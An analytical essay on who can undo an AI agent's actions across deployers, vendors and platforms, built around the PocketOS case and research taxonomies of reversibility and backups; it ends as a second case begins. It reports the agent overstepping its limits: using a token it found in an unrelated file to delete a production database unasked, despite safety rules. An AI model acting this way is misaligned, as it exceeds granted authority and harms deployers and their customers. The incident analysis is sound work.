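# Who can undo an AI agent's actions when several organizations are involved

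## The parties to an agent deployment and the PocketOS deletion

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on computer systems by running commands, editing files and sending requests to online services. Those systems often belong to several organizations. A company may rent the agent from one supplier and keep its data with another, so the people who gave the agent a task cannot always undo its damaging mistakes themselves. Undoing an action means removing its effect with a later step, whether or not everything returns to its exact earlier state.

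On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American software company, with one command, and the database's backups disappeared with it. About two days later, the data was restored from a copy that PocketOS could neither see nor access. PocketOS and the cloud company that hosted the database both published accounts of what happened, which disagree in places.

### The organizations involved

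PocketOS sells software to rental businesses, mainly car rental firms, which use it for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. It was the deployer, the organization that puts an agent to work on its own tasks and data. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from the US company Anysphere, the agent vendor. Cursor lets users choose among language models, and PocketOS had chosen Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, the model developer, trained that model. Railway, a cloud company, ran the servers that held the database. It was the platform, the service on whose systems the agent's action took effect.

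Press reports sometimes confuse these roles. The ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product. The error matters for recovery because Railway could restore a database on its own servers but had no control over how Cursor behaved.

Everyone else the deletion affected was a counterparty, with or without a contract. The car rental firms paid PocketOS for its software. The people who had booked cars dealt with the rental firms, and many had probably never heard of PocketOS. Stripe, which processed payments, was also a counterparty, and its records turned out to be useful.

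### From a staging task to a deleted database

Jer Crane, who founded and runs PocketOS, gave the fullest account of the sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He posted it on X on Saturday 25 April, while the recent data was still missing.

The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a version of the software for testing changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login detail wasn't what the system expected. The agent then deleted a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers, apparently to fix the problem. Nobody had told it to delete anything.

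To do that, the agent needed a token, a stored credential that lets software act on an account. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses through Railway's command-line tool. When critics said that Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, "Didn't give it access, it found it." That fairly describes what PocketOS intended, but an agent that can read a file can also use any working credential in it, and PocketOS had left this token in a file the agent could read.

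The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway instructions. The request contained the token, the command volumeDelete and the identifier of one volume. Railway's servers accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume. Crane said it took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, the live one the rental firms depended on.

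It is less certain why a task in staging reached production data. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane called this a confession. *Empty Pockets*, an article on the software-failure site The Daily WTF, objects that a language model cannot report on its own reasoning. It produces a plausible answer from the text in its context, including the rules it has just broken. The objection is sound, so the "confession" is weak evidence about causes. One commenter on the discussion site Hacker News inferred from Crane's post that PocketOS used the same volume for staging and production. That would explain the result, but neither Crane nor Railway has confirmed it.

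Crane says that PocketOS's project settings included explicit safety instructions and that Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems. In another post, which a Hacker News commenter quoted, he added that Cursor had been in plan mode, which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves. The Daily WTF reads the documentation more narrowly: Cursor blocks unsafe operations in its own tools and asks for approval before using outside tools, unless the user has turned approval off. Neither reading establishes why this request went through. Anysphere could have explained it, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic after the recovery.

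### The weekend without the data

Crane says he publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and its head of solutions on X within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

PocketOS meanwhile restored its software from a three-month-old backup. The Daily WTF infers that PocketOS must once have kept backups outside Railway's volume system and then stopped, which fits the facts, though Crane does not say where the old copy came from. The backup lacked the last three months of reservations and every customer who had signed up in that time. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries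 and email confirmations.

News reports commonly describe a 30-hour outage, and *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) uses the phrase "30-plus-hour". The figure seems to come from Crane's post, where it measures the time from the deletion to when Crane wrote the post, not the time recovery took. By then the software was running again on old data, but the recent data stayed missing for roughly another day.

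The following table sets out what each party held once the database had gone, and what it could do with it.

| Party | Role | What it held | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deployer | The token, the agent's project rules, a three-month-old backup | Halt the agent, revoke the token, restore the old backup |
| Anysphere | Agent vendor | Cursor's built-in rules and approval settings | Change how Cursor behaves in future |
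| Anthropic | Model developer | The model | Change how later models behave |
| Railway | Platform | The delete command and the surviving recent copy | Restore the recent data |
| Stripe | Counterparty | Payment histories | Supply records for rebuilding bookings |
| Car rental firms | Counterparties | Their own calendars and emails | Re-enter bookings by hand |
| People renting cars | Counterparties | Their booking confirmations | Show them at the counter |

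Anysphere and Anthropic, the two companies whose technology chose the action, have no role in the recovery in either account. The database was not on their servers, and nothing suggests that either company had a copy.

### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Railway replied on Tuesday 28 April through its developer relations engineer, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms Crane's central claims that the agent found a token on the user's machine and called volumeDelete on a production volume, and that Railway's API executed the request. He and Crane disagree about the token, the documentation and the backups.

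Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it permits everything, and that Railway offers no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answered that Railway has several levels of access, from a whole account down to a single project and environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest. He wrote that a token with the right permissions was available, but conceded that Railway's screens did not make the choice obvious.

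The Daily WTF's writer tested this by creating a project token. Railway set the token's scope based on where in the product the user created it, and didn't let the user choose. Even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment, so a token for changing web addresses in production could also delete production volumes. On this evidence, Crane was wrong that Railway's tokens had no limits at all, but he was right that Railway offered no token that could only manage web addresses, which was the point that mattered for his case.

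Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and complains that Railway had buried it. Abdelwahab does not dispute the line or discuss how prominent it was. The line shows that Railway had told its customers about the danger, and also that PocketOS relied on these backups without knowing how they worked. Crane more or less granted this on Hacker News, writing that PocketOS had "trusted the backups of a heavily used infrastructure company".

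The disagreement over backups matters most for recovery. Crane believed that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume itself, and so within the same blast radius (everything that one credential or command can damage). According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps the backups that a customer schedules and also keeps its own "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data center. It makes the disaster backups whether or not the customer has scheduled any. The agent's command set off a cascading delete, which deletes an item and everything attached to it, and this made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in Railway's control panel.

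Abdelwahab does not explicitly say which backups supplied the recovered data. Leib's report says it came from the offsite disaster backups. That is the natural reading of Abdelwahab's post, but the phrase "look unavailable" could also mean that the ordinary backups had survived. Either way, PocketOS staff saw no backups in the control panel and concluded that none existed. Crane's description of the storage was probably mistaken, but he had no way to find that out from his side of the account.

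### How the data came back

Some published accounts end with the three-month-old backup. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" in an AI-written summary. The Daily WTF also treated the old backup as the final outcome until it added an update. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* includes both Crane's statement that PocketOS was rebuilding its records from Stripe and email and Railway's statement that it had restored the data.

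The first-hand statements are consistent when read in date order. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that PocketOS had restored the old backup and still had large gaps. He then posted that Cooper had messaged him: "They have recovered the data (thank God!)." Leib dates this news to Sunday, while Farrant gives Monday and Tom's Hardware reproduces the post with the date 27 April; time zones may explain the difference. Cooper confirmed the restoration to ABC News, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data". The old backup was therefore a stopgap, and Railway's copy was the final recovery. The claim that all the data came back is Railway's own. Nobody has published when Railway made that copy, so outsiders cannot calculate how many minutes or hours of bookings it lacked.

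Cooper and Crane agree that the restoration took thirty minutes from when they spoke, so most of the delay came before the technical work. The cause of the delay is unclear because Crane's statements are hard to reconcile. In his first post, Crane says Cooper replied to the alert on X, but then complains that Cooper had not personally responded in public. In his later post, he says Cooper "stepped in fast" from "the moment he found out". Perhaps Cooper saw the alert early and learned only on Sunday that his staff had not resolved it. A usable copy existed throughout the weekend, but for most of that time nobody who could restore it had done so.

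### Restoration, compensation and containment

PocketOS and Railway used different kinds of remedy that weekend, and the differences recur in every later case.

Restoration returns a system to a recorded earlier state. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway later restored a recent copy. An older copy lacks more recent data, so the first restoration left the rental firms without their current bookings. Restoration can also create new errors. After PocketOS loaded the old backup, its newest customers were missing from its database, but Stripe was still billing them. Railway's recovery was also incomplete, because a copy from Friday cannot contain bookings that rental firms entered on Saturday. Somebody at PocketOS presumably had to merge the two sets of records.

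Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without restoring the exact earlier state. One example is re-entering a reservation from an email confirmation, which gets the customer the car, although the new record may lack details from the old one. Another would be refunding a customer who found no car waiting. Compensation often requires help from people who had no part in the mistake, and on that Saturday the rental firms' employees did much of the work.

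Containment stops further damage but does not reverse what has already happened. PocketOS could halt the agent and revoke the token on its own, and these steps would have prevented a second deletion. But when a single command finishes in nine seconds, hardly any damage is left to prevent by the time a person reacts. Containment would have been far more useful if the agent had been deleting customer records one at a time over an afternoon.

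These remedies could not undo all of the harm. The deletion had already disrupted the rental firms' business on Saturday morning, before the database was recovered on Sunday.

### What Railway changed

Railway already delayed volume deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Cooper told ABC News that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint", an older entry point to the API that lacked the delay.

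Within days Railway extended the 48-hour period to API deletions, which are now soft deletes that hide the data at once and destroy it only after a set period. Railway also began to delay deleting backups, so they no longer disappear together with the volume. After sungkhum raised the incident on Railway's customer forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply on the company's behalf confirmed the new two-day grace period for API deletions and explained that dashboard deletions had always had one.

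Crane had first asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as an approval by text message. The Daily WTF was skeptical, arguing that most cloud providers treat a valid credential as sufficient proof of intent. A Hacker News commenter made a more practical objection to simple confirmation prompts: the agent would just have answered yes. This doesn't defeat Crane's proposal, since he wanted the approval to come through a separate channel, but it does show why a delay is attractive. A delay works even when the agent is confident and wrong, as long as a person notices in time, and Crane noticed within minutes. Under the new rule, PocketOS could probably have reversed the deletion that same afternoon without help from Railway's staff.

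He also wanted tokens that customers can limit to particular operations, but Abdelwahab promised only to review how Railway presents the existing levels. He wanted providers to publish commitments on recovery too, but Abdelwahab's post contains none. Railway has since given customers more control over restoration. Its *Changelog #0306* (2026), dated 4 September, describes a new command that restores a Postgres database, a widely used type, to a chosen moment, such as thirty minutes earlier. The command creates the restored version as a separate service and leaves the existing database untouched, so a mistaken restoration does not destroy anything further. Railway offers the command to agents as well as to people.

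### Copy, authority and obligation

Soon after the PocketOS recovery, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A command run inside the database had deleted the business's bookings, customer list and financial records, and the dashboard showed no backups. The customer cited Abdelwahab's post about disaster backups and asked Railway's engineers to check for one.

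The accepted answer in the thread was that Railway could not reverse the data loss without backups that the customer had set up. PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume, which the answer classed as an infrastructure event, and Railway keeps safeguards for those. In this customer's case, the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid instruction from its user. The customer accepted the distinction and began trying to reconstruct the data from the database's own log files, but remarked that the post had "arguably created the impression that Railway protects against more than it does".

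Both businesses had lost live data on Railway, but Railway restored it for only one. Three questions help explain such differences and apply to any damaging action by an agent.

Railway had a copy of PocketOS's recent data from before the deletion, and Stripe and the rental firms had a fraction of it.

On 24 April, only Railway's staff had the authority and credentials to restore the database. The agent could delete the volume with a token from the files of its deployer, PocketOS, but PocketOS had no credential that could restore it. Abdelwahab writes that there was then "no way to undo" a deletion made through the API.

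The case does not clearly establish who is obliged to act. Crane had contacted lawyers by Saturday, before he knew that the data was recoverable. Cooper's team then restored it, and neither Cooper nor Abdelwahab said that a contract had required the restoration.

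## Which agent actions can be reversed, and by whom

PocketOS could not reverse the deletion of its database, but Railway could. Labelling the delete command "irreversible" beforehand would therefore have been accurate for PocketOS but not for Railway.

Researchers who classify agents' actions usually label each action without considering who could undo it. For example, *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate software through its screens, labels clearing a draft text field as reversible. It labels sending a mistaken notification as compensatable, because a cancellation message can follow, and deleting an account archive as irreversible. But an administrator who kept a copy could restore the archive.

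### Five classes and three conditions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, define reversibility partly by who can undo the action. They sort an agent's calls to its tools (the functions through which it acts on other software) into five classes, R0 to R4, and suggest a rule for how freely an agent may act in each class.

| Class | Name | Criterion | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
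| R0 | No effect | Nothing outside changes | Act alone |
| R1 | Restorable | The party has a record of the earlier state and can write it back, and nobody outside its control has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; the class also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical objects | Ask every time |
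| R4 | Irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without explicit authorization |

R1 corresponds to restoration and R2 to compensation. Each class assumes that the call succeeds as requested. Each applies to one "principal", the actor whose existing authority and means of recovery are being assessed.

Exact restoration, and therefore R1, depends on three conditions. First, a full record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history that the principal can access or in a copy made before the action. A deletion destroys the information needed to reverse it, so *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents working on shared systems, has each tool save the information needed for reversal immediately before it runs.

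Second, the principal must already be able to restore the earlier state without anyone else's help. An audit log can meet the first condition but not this one, because it may show exactly what a record used to contain without giving its readers the right to change that record.

Third, an action can be reversed only if no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any message deliberately sent to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete it later. Similarly, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that reverting a file on one's own computer does not retract a software release that others have downloaded. Compensation has the same limit. A refund may repair a mistaken payment, but it cannot reverse an unauthorized disclosure, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes.

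The boundary is less clear when a change triggers a notification as a side effect. Waghmare and Sufi classify the change and ignore the notification, though they admit this convention needs clearer guidance. They classify other calls by their worst effect and assign R4 to any tool their system does not recognize.

### One deletion assessed for three parties

Waghmare and Sufi give each tool one base class. Their definitions can also be applied to a single action several times, treating a different party as the principal each time. The example below is an inference from those definitions, not a result they report.

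Suppose an agent deletes a file of next month's bookings that a software company stores with a cloud provider. The software still runs. The provider keeps deleted files for thirty days, and only its staff can restore them. A car rental firm that uses the software can re-enter its own bookings through its ordinary login, because it has an email confirmation for each one. Nobody outside these companies has relied on the incomplete list yet.

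| Party | Record of the earlier state | What it can do alone | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company (deployer) | None that it can reach | Ask the provider or the rental firm | R3 |
| Cloud provider (platform) | The deleted file | Put the file back | R1 |
| Rental firm (counterparty) | Emails about its own bookings | Re-enter those bookings | R2 |

The deployer's agent caused the loss, but the deployer is the least able of the three parties to undo it. The rental firm can't restore the file, but it can recreate its own bookings well enough with some typing.

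The classes also change over time. After thirty days the provider destroys its copy and moves from R1 to R3, because recovery then depends on the rental firm's emails. The rental firm stays at R2. If the firm turns a driver away because the booking is missing, an outsider has acted on the changed state. The provider then no longer meets the third condition, even if it still has the file, and restoring the file would not undo the driver's lost morning.

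This example leaves the service running because R3 includes every change to availability. A deletion that takes a live service down, as PocketOS's did, would arguably be R3 for the platform as well as the deployer. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 covers both actions that need a human to recover from them and all changes to availability. For an outage, the label may therefore not show that one party has a complete copy and can restore it within minutes.

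None of the five classes implies a duty to reverse an action. R1 means that the provider can restore the file, even if it is entitled to refuse.

### What the registry and its review show

To apply the classes, Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside software, and an MCP server is a program that gives an agent tools, such as one for reading a code repository or changing a customer record.

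The registry puts 333 tools (62.1%) in R0, 31 (5.8%) in R1, 18 (3.4%) in R2, 39 (7.3%) in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. The R0 tools only read. Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half are in R4 and fewer than one in six are in R1.

These shares describe draft labels, which Waghmare and Sufi wrote and audited with AI assistance. The shares don't measure how often agents cause irreversible harm. The base label reflects the broadest action a tool can take, so a tool that can run any database update gets R4, even though many updates are easy to reverse. More specific rules can lower the class for particular requests. The software applied those rules consistently in all 738 checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks don't show whether the classes are accurate.

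A review of 150 tools casts more doubt on the labels. Of the 148 tools that received ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were rated higher and six were rated lower. Sufi, one of the two coauthors, was the only reviewer. Sufi approved ratings proposed by an AI system in batches for 139 tools, supplied another nine interactively, and left two tools unrated for lack of evidence.

Most of the mismatches are in the middle of the scale. The review confirmed 58 of the 68 labels it covered in R0 and R4, but only 17 of the 80 rated labels in R1, R2 and R3. It covered all 31 tools labeled restorable in the registry, keeping one in R1 and moving 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4.

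Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences partly to assumptions about who can perform the recovery, and partly to assumptions about outside observers and possible failures. That fits the bookings example, where the choice among the three middle classes depends only on who can perform the recovery. The support is weak, however, because the AI system proposed most of the ratings, some of its suggestions contained errors, and no independent person rated the same tools. The 50.7% match rate is little evidence of which set of labels is right, but it suggests that a tool's name and description don't give enough information for two assessments to agree.

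Knowing the action and the party is sometimes not enough to tell whether the action can be reversed. In another of their tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, though the test setups differed somewhat. Unsaved text in a rich text editor was lost in all three.

### What the protocol's hints leave out

MCP has its own, simpler labels, called tool annotations. The company or developer that writes a server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, which the Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, defines as follows:

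- **Read-only:** the tool does not change its environment. If the hint is missing, software should assume that it does.
- **Destructive:** the tool may do more than add things. The default is yes.
- **Idempotent:** repeating the same call has no additional effect. The default is no.
- **Open-world:** the tool deals with an unpredictable set of outside entities, as a web search does. The default is yes.

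None of the four hints directly indicates whether an action can be reversed. Emailing a customer doesn't have to count as destructive, because it only adds something, but nobody can undo it once the customer has read the email. Deleting a file can be idempotent, because deleting it twice does no more damage than deleting it once, but that doesn't mean the file can be restored.

Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes to compare them with the registry. Read-only tools became R0. Of the rest, open-world tools became R4, destructive closed-world tools became R3, and other closed-world tools became R1. Among the 481 tools with usable hints, the translated class differed from the registry's for 118 (24.5%). It was higher than the registry's for 85 tools and lower for 33.

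Part of that disagreement arises because the translation cannot produce R2, so it misses all 13 comparable tools with that label. The effect on permission requests is more informative. If an agent had to ask permission for tools labeled R2 or higher, relying on the hints would make it skip the request for 20 tools where the registry's labels require one and add a request for 41 where they do not. The registry's labels are drafts, so these figures count disagreements, not errors in the hints.

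Clients also have to trust the server that supplies the hints. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) warns that a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. It advises developers to use hints for warnings and confirmation prompts, and to rely on stricter controls for guarantees. It also reports that many servers supply no hints.

A hint cannot specify the inverse of an action, who has authority to restore, the cost of compensation or the retention window. The changes listed for the 28 July specification add no fields for these (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol's interest group on annotations considers it an open question whether hints should be able to change between calls. Hints about reversibility would need to change, because a deletion that a platform can reverse on Monday may be permanent by Friday.

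### How restoring the old state erases later work

Even a party that meets all three conditions for R1 can do harm by restoring. In the bookings example, the rental firm may have re-entered half its bookings before the provider restores the old file. If the old file overwrites the new one, the firm loses that work.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with files. An agent edited a text file, and in some tests another writer then edited it too. The researchers then tried three ways of reversing the agent's edit. They repeated each test on four versions of the text.

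| Later change | Restore the whole old file | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later work erased | No restoration; later work kept | Agent's edit removed; later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work erased | No restoration; later work kept | No restoration; later work kept |

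All four versions gave the same result in every cell. The cautious methods kept the later work partly by leaving the job unfinished, so a person has to choose between the two edits.

They found the same problem in Git, which programmers use to record versions of code. After an agent saved a change and a colleague saved another, the command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's change from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. In a SQLite database, an agent created a table and another writer added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact original state but also deleted the other writer's row. A check that only compared the database with its earlier state would have reported success.

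The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims, used artificial data on local machines, and had the writers act one after another. The tests show that the failure can happen, but not how often. They also didn't include a second organization that might refuse access, so they didn't test the authority condition.

In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on a larger set of artificial tasks. Their agents modify their own harness, the software around a model that holds its prompts, tools and settings. In each of 300 tasks, one change was followed by a second, legitimate one, and the test was to remove only the first. Restoring a full snapshot always failed because it discards every later change. A narrower snapshot, covering only what the first change had touched, succeeded in all 300 tasks when the second change was elsewhere, and in 159 when both changes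 were in the same part of the harness. Recovery programs written by a model did worse, succeeding in 243 and 131 tasks respectively.

The aim in all these tests is selective undo. *Baseline* (2025) describes this as the result that would have followed if one operation had never happened but all the later ones had. This is hard when later operations depend on the mistaken one. Brown and Patterson's *Undo for Operators* describes an earlier approach, built for an email store. It replays users' logged actions on the repaired system and compensates for any inconsistencies that outsiders can see.

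Replay needs a log of what everyone did after the mistake, and several organizations may each have only part of it. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway had Friday's data, while the rental firms knew which cars they had handed over on Saturday. A platform that restores a database usually can't tell which later entries are real bookings and which are further mistakes. The deployer often can, but may be unable to restore anything. In their conclusion, Waghmare and Sufi call for protecting later work, as well as for a saved state and the authority to restore it, but their definition of R1 doesn't include protecting later work.

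### The reversibility ratio

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, start from a different problem: a user changes the instructions while an agent is already at work. How much of the finished work the agent can adapt depends, they argue, on which of its actions it can take back. They use four classes:

- **Idempotent (I):** the action does not change the outside world, like reading a file.
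- **Reversible (R):** an inverse action exists, and performing it after the original leaves the world exactly as it was. Creating a file and then deleting it is an example.
- **Compensable (K):** no exact inverse exists, but a further action leaves the world acceptable under the new instructions, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- **Irreversible (X):** no compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive. One example is deleting unique data without a backup.

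The first definition from Zhai and colleagues is flawed because its wording and formula disagree. The wording requires an action to leave the world unchanged, which keeps deletions out of the harmless class. The formula requires only that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is the ordinary meaning of "idempotent" and is true of deletions.

From the classes they calculate a reversibility ratio for a task T:

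ρ(T) = (number of available tools in class I or R) ÷ (number of all available tools)

If nineteen of an agent's twenty tools read data or make exactly reversible changes, its ratio is 0.95, even if the remaining tool can delete the company's database. The ratio gives that tool the same weight as one that sends an unwanted email, so a high ratio is poor evidence that an agent is safe to run unsupervised.

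Zhai and colleagues infer that an agent taking n steps will be expected to take at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs. For the agent above, that means at least five in every hundred steps. The inference requires an assumption about how often the agent uses each tool, because ρ is a proportion of tools, not calls. An agent that constantly calls the delete tool will take far more of these actions than the formula suggests, while one that never calls it will take none with that tool.

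Their main result is more solid, though it follows directly from the definitions. Once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions, better planning cannot remove the need to compensate for it. If the conflicting action is irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the instructions at all. The remedy is to change the tools, for instance by adding a cancellation function to an online service, but deployers seldom control those tools. For example, the delete command belonged to Railway, so PocketOS could only ask Railway to change it.

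Zhai and colleagues tested their method in 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. Going back only to the first conflicting action discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and the results were of similar quality. The tools were simulated and came labeled with their reversibility class, so the runs cannot show whether such labels would be accurate for real tools.

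The definitions also don't specify which party must be able to reverse an action. Class X includes data "without backup", for example, but the definitions leave open whose backup counts. One way to fix this, again an inference, is to assess each action separately for each party p and calculate a ratio ρ(T, p) for that party. Deleting the bookings file would then lower the deployer's ratio but not the cloud provider's, even though the agent and its tools are the same.

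*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) avoids the averaging problem by scoring a sequence of actions by its least reversible step, so a single irreversible step brings the score to zero. A human curator records how each tool's effects can be reversed or offset, and the system blocks a call that scores below 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method improved task results in only eight of eighteen combinations of model and test domain, and Kang and colleagues caution that those results don't directly measure prevented harm. The curator's entries cover tools, conditions and losses, but not the organization that would have to carry out the reversal.

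Of these schemes, only Waghmare and Sufi's includes the acting party's authority in its definition. Even their registry has no entry for another party that could restore the data, so a deployer can't tell from an R3 label whether to call its cloud provider or its customers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes letting affected people, such as customers, find the record of an agent's action through a public contact point, without access to the deployer's controls. A rental firm could then at least report the missing bookings to someone who can see what the agent did.

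## Backups, delayed deletion and the provider's own copies

A business may have several copies of its data, made in different ways, and a command that destroys one can leave another intact. Some of these copies belong to the cloud provider, including the one used to restore PocketOS's data.

### Kinds of copy

A snapshot records the contents of a disk or database at one moment. According to Railway's reference page *Backups*, the company keeps daily snapshots for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. Customers can restore them from the control panel, but only into the same project and environment.

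Deleting a resource often deletes its snapshots too. On Railway, a cascading delete removes a volume's snapshots along with the volume. According to *Deleting a DB instance*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), deleting a database also deletes its automated backups in the same region unless the customer chooses to keep them. Snapshots the customer took manually survive, as do backups already replicated to another region. The customer can also request a final snapshot as part of the deletion.

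Point-in-time recovery can restore a database to a moment between snapshots. The database logs every change, and the service replays that log on top of an older full copy, up to the chosen moment. Railway's version reaches back about four weeks. It can't go back past the first full copy made after the customer turned the feature on, so turning it on after a mistake doesn't help.

A logical dump is an export file that the customer can store anywhere. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends it as the only kind of customer backup that survives the deletion of a volume or project. The guide suggests scheduling dumps to a separate storage bucket, but its worked example creates the bucket inside the same project. A bucket in another account or with another company would be safer.

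Soft delete delays the deletion of the original data, so it doesn't need a separate copy. Deleting a volume on Railway was final until August 2025, when the company introduced a 48-hour delay (Railway, 2025). Customers can't browse or attach the volume normally during the delay, according to an automated reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. Another automated reply, in *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), tells a customer to look for a restoration link in the account's email. In July 2026, prabhuthedev03 (2026) reported in *Restore deleted PostgreSQL volume within 48-hour window* that no such email had arrived, and asked staff to act before the 48 hours ended. AWS's *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin* describes a similar feature for disk volumes, which customers can restore themselves from a console page.

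Versioning applies the same idea to single files. When someone overwrites or deletes a file, the storage service keeps the earlier version.

Backups, delayed deletion and the provider's own copies can all fail if the agent holds a powerful enough token. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* lists commands for creating, restoring and deleting backups alongside the one for deleting volumes. An immutable backup guards against this because, in its strictest form, nobody can change or delete it before a set date, whatever their permissions. Atlassian, the maker of Jira, keeps immutable backups for 30 days (Atlassian, 2022). Some companies keep these backups in a separate vault and require several people to approve a restore.

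Providers also keep copies for their own purposes, such as Railway's disaster backups. Customers normally can't see these copies, so their agents can't reach them either.

The table shows the usual arrangement, though settings and products vary.

| Copy | Who can see it | Who can delete it | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Customer | Anyone with a suitable token; often goes with the original | Customer |
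| Soft-deleted data | Customer, in part | Provider, when the window closes | Customer, through a console or emailed link |
| Earlier file version | Customer | Anyone with permission to delete versions | Customer |
| Immutable backup | Its owner | Nobody before the set date | Its owner |
| Logical dump stored elsewhere | Customer | Whoever controls that storage | Customer, on any provider |
| Provider's disaster copy | Provider's staff | Provider | Provider's staff |

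### The condition for recovery

A copy can reverse a damaging action only if it predates the action and lies outside the agent's blast radius. It must also last until somebody notices the damage and reaches a person who can restore the data. The timing can be written as:

R > D + E

R is how long the copy survives after the action. D (detection) is the time until somebody notices, and E (escalation) is the time from then until a person with the right authority secures the copy. The restoration itself need not finish within R, because that person can usually stop the copy from expiring. Railway's API, for instance, has a command that locks a backup against expiry.

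Suppose an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on Friday and the platform keeps soft-deleted data for 48 hours, until 18:00 on Sunday. Staff discover the loss at 09:00 on Monday, 15 hours too late. If they had checked at 09:00 on Sunday, or if the window had been 72 hours, they would have had nine hours left to recover the volume. That is plenty for a customer who only has to click a link, but perhaps not for one waiting in a support queue.

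Two days is therefore a reasonable safeguard against a mistake that takes down a busy service, because users complain at once, but it is a poor one for a database that nobody opens at weekends.

Wrong edits are harder to reverse than deletions because they may go unnoticed for weeks while the system keeps making snapshots of the damaged data. The last clean snapshot may also be almost a full interval old when the agent acts. To find how long a clean copy is certain to last, subtract the interval from the retention period. Railway's schedules give these results, provided that nobody deletes the volume itself:

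| Schedule | Interval | Kept for | Clean copy certain for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1 day | 6 days | 5 days |
| Weekly | 7 days | 27 days | 20 days |
| Monthly | 30 days | 89 days | 59 days |

If a business uses all three schedules and finds an agent's error ten days after it happened, every surviving daily snapshot contains it. The newest clean copy is a weekly one, taken up to seven days before the error. Restoring that copy in full would lose up to 17 days of work, seven from before the error and ten from after it. If the business finds the error after 40 days, only a monthly copy is certain to be clean, and restoring it could lose up to 70 days of work.

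A restoration's recovery point is the amount of recent data it loses, and its recovery time is how long it takes. Users of a service that is down wait longer than the recovery time because they also wait through D and E. Railway's guide advises customers to restore a dump into a scratch database, then write down how long the test took and how old the dump was. Those two numbers are better evidence than a backup schedule, which gives only the intended recovery point.

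### DataTalks.Club: a snapshot only AWS could see

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and related subjects. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, kept two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards in a database on AWS. On 26 February 2026, the coding agent Claude Code deleted the database. Anthropic was both the agent vendor and the model developer. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* is Grigorev's detailed post-mortem, published under the name alexeyondata.

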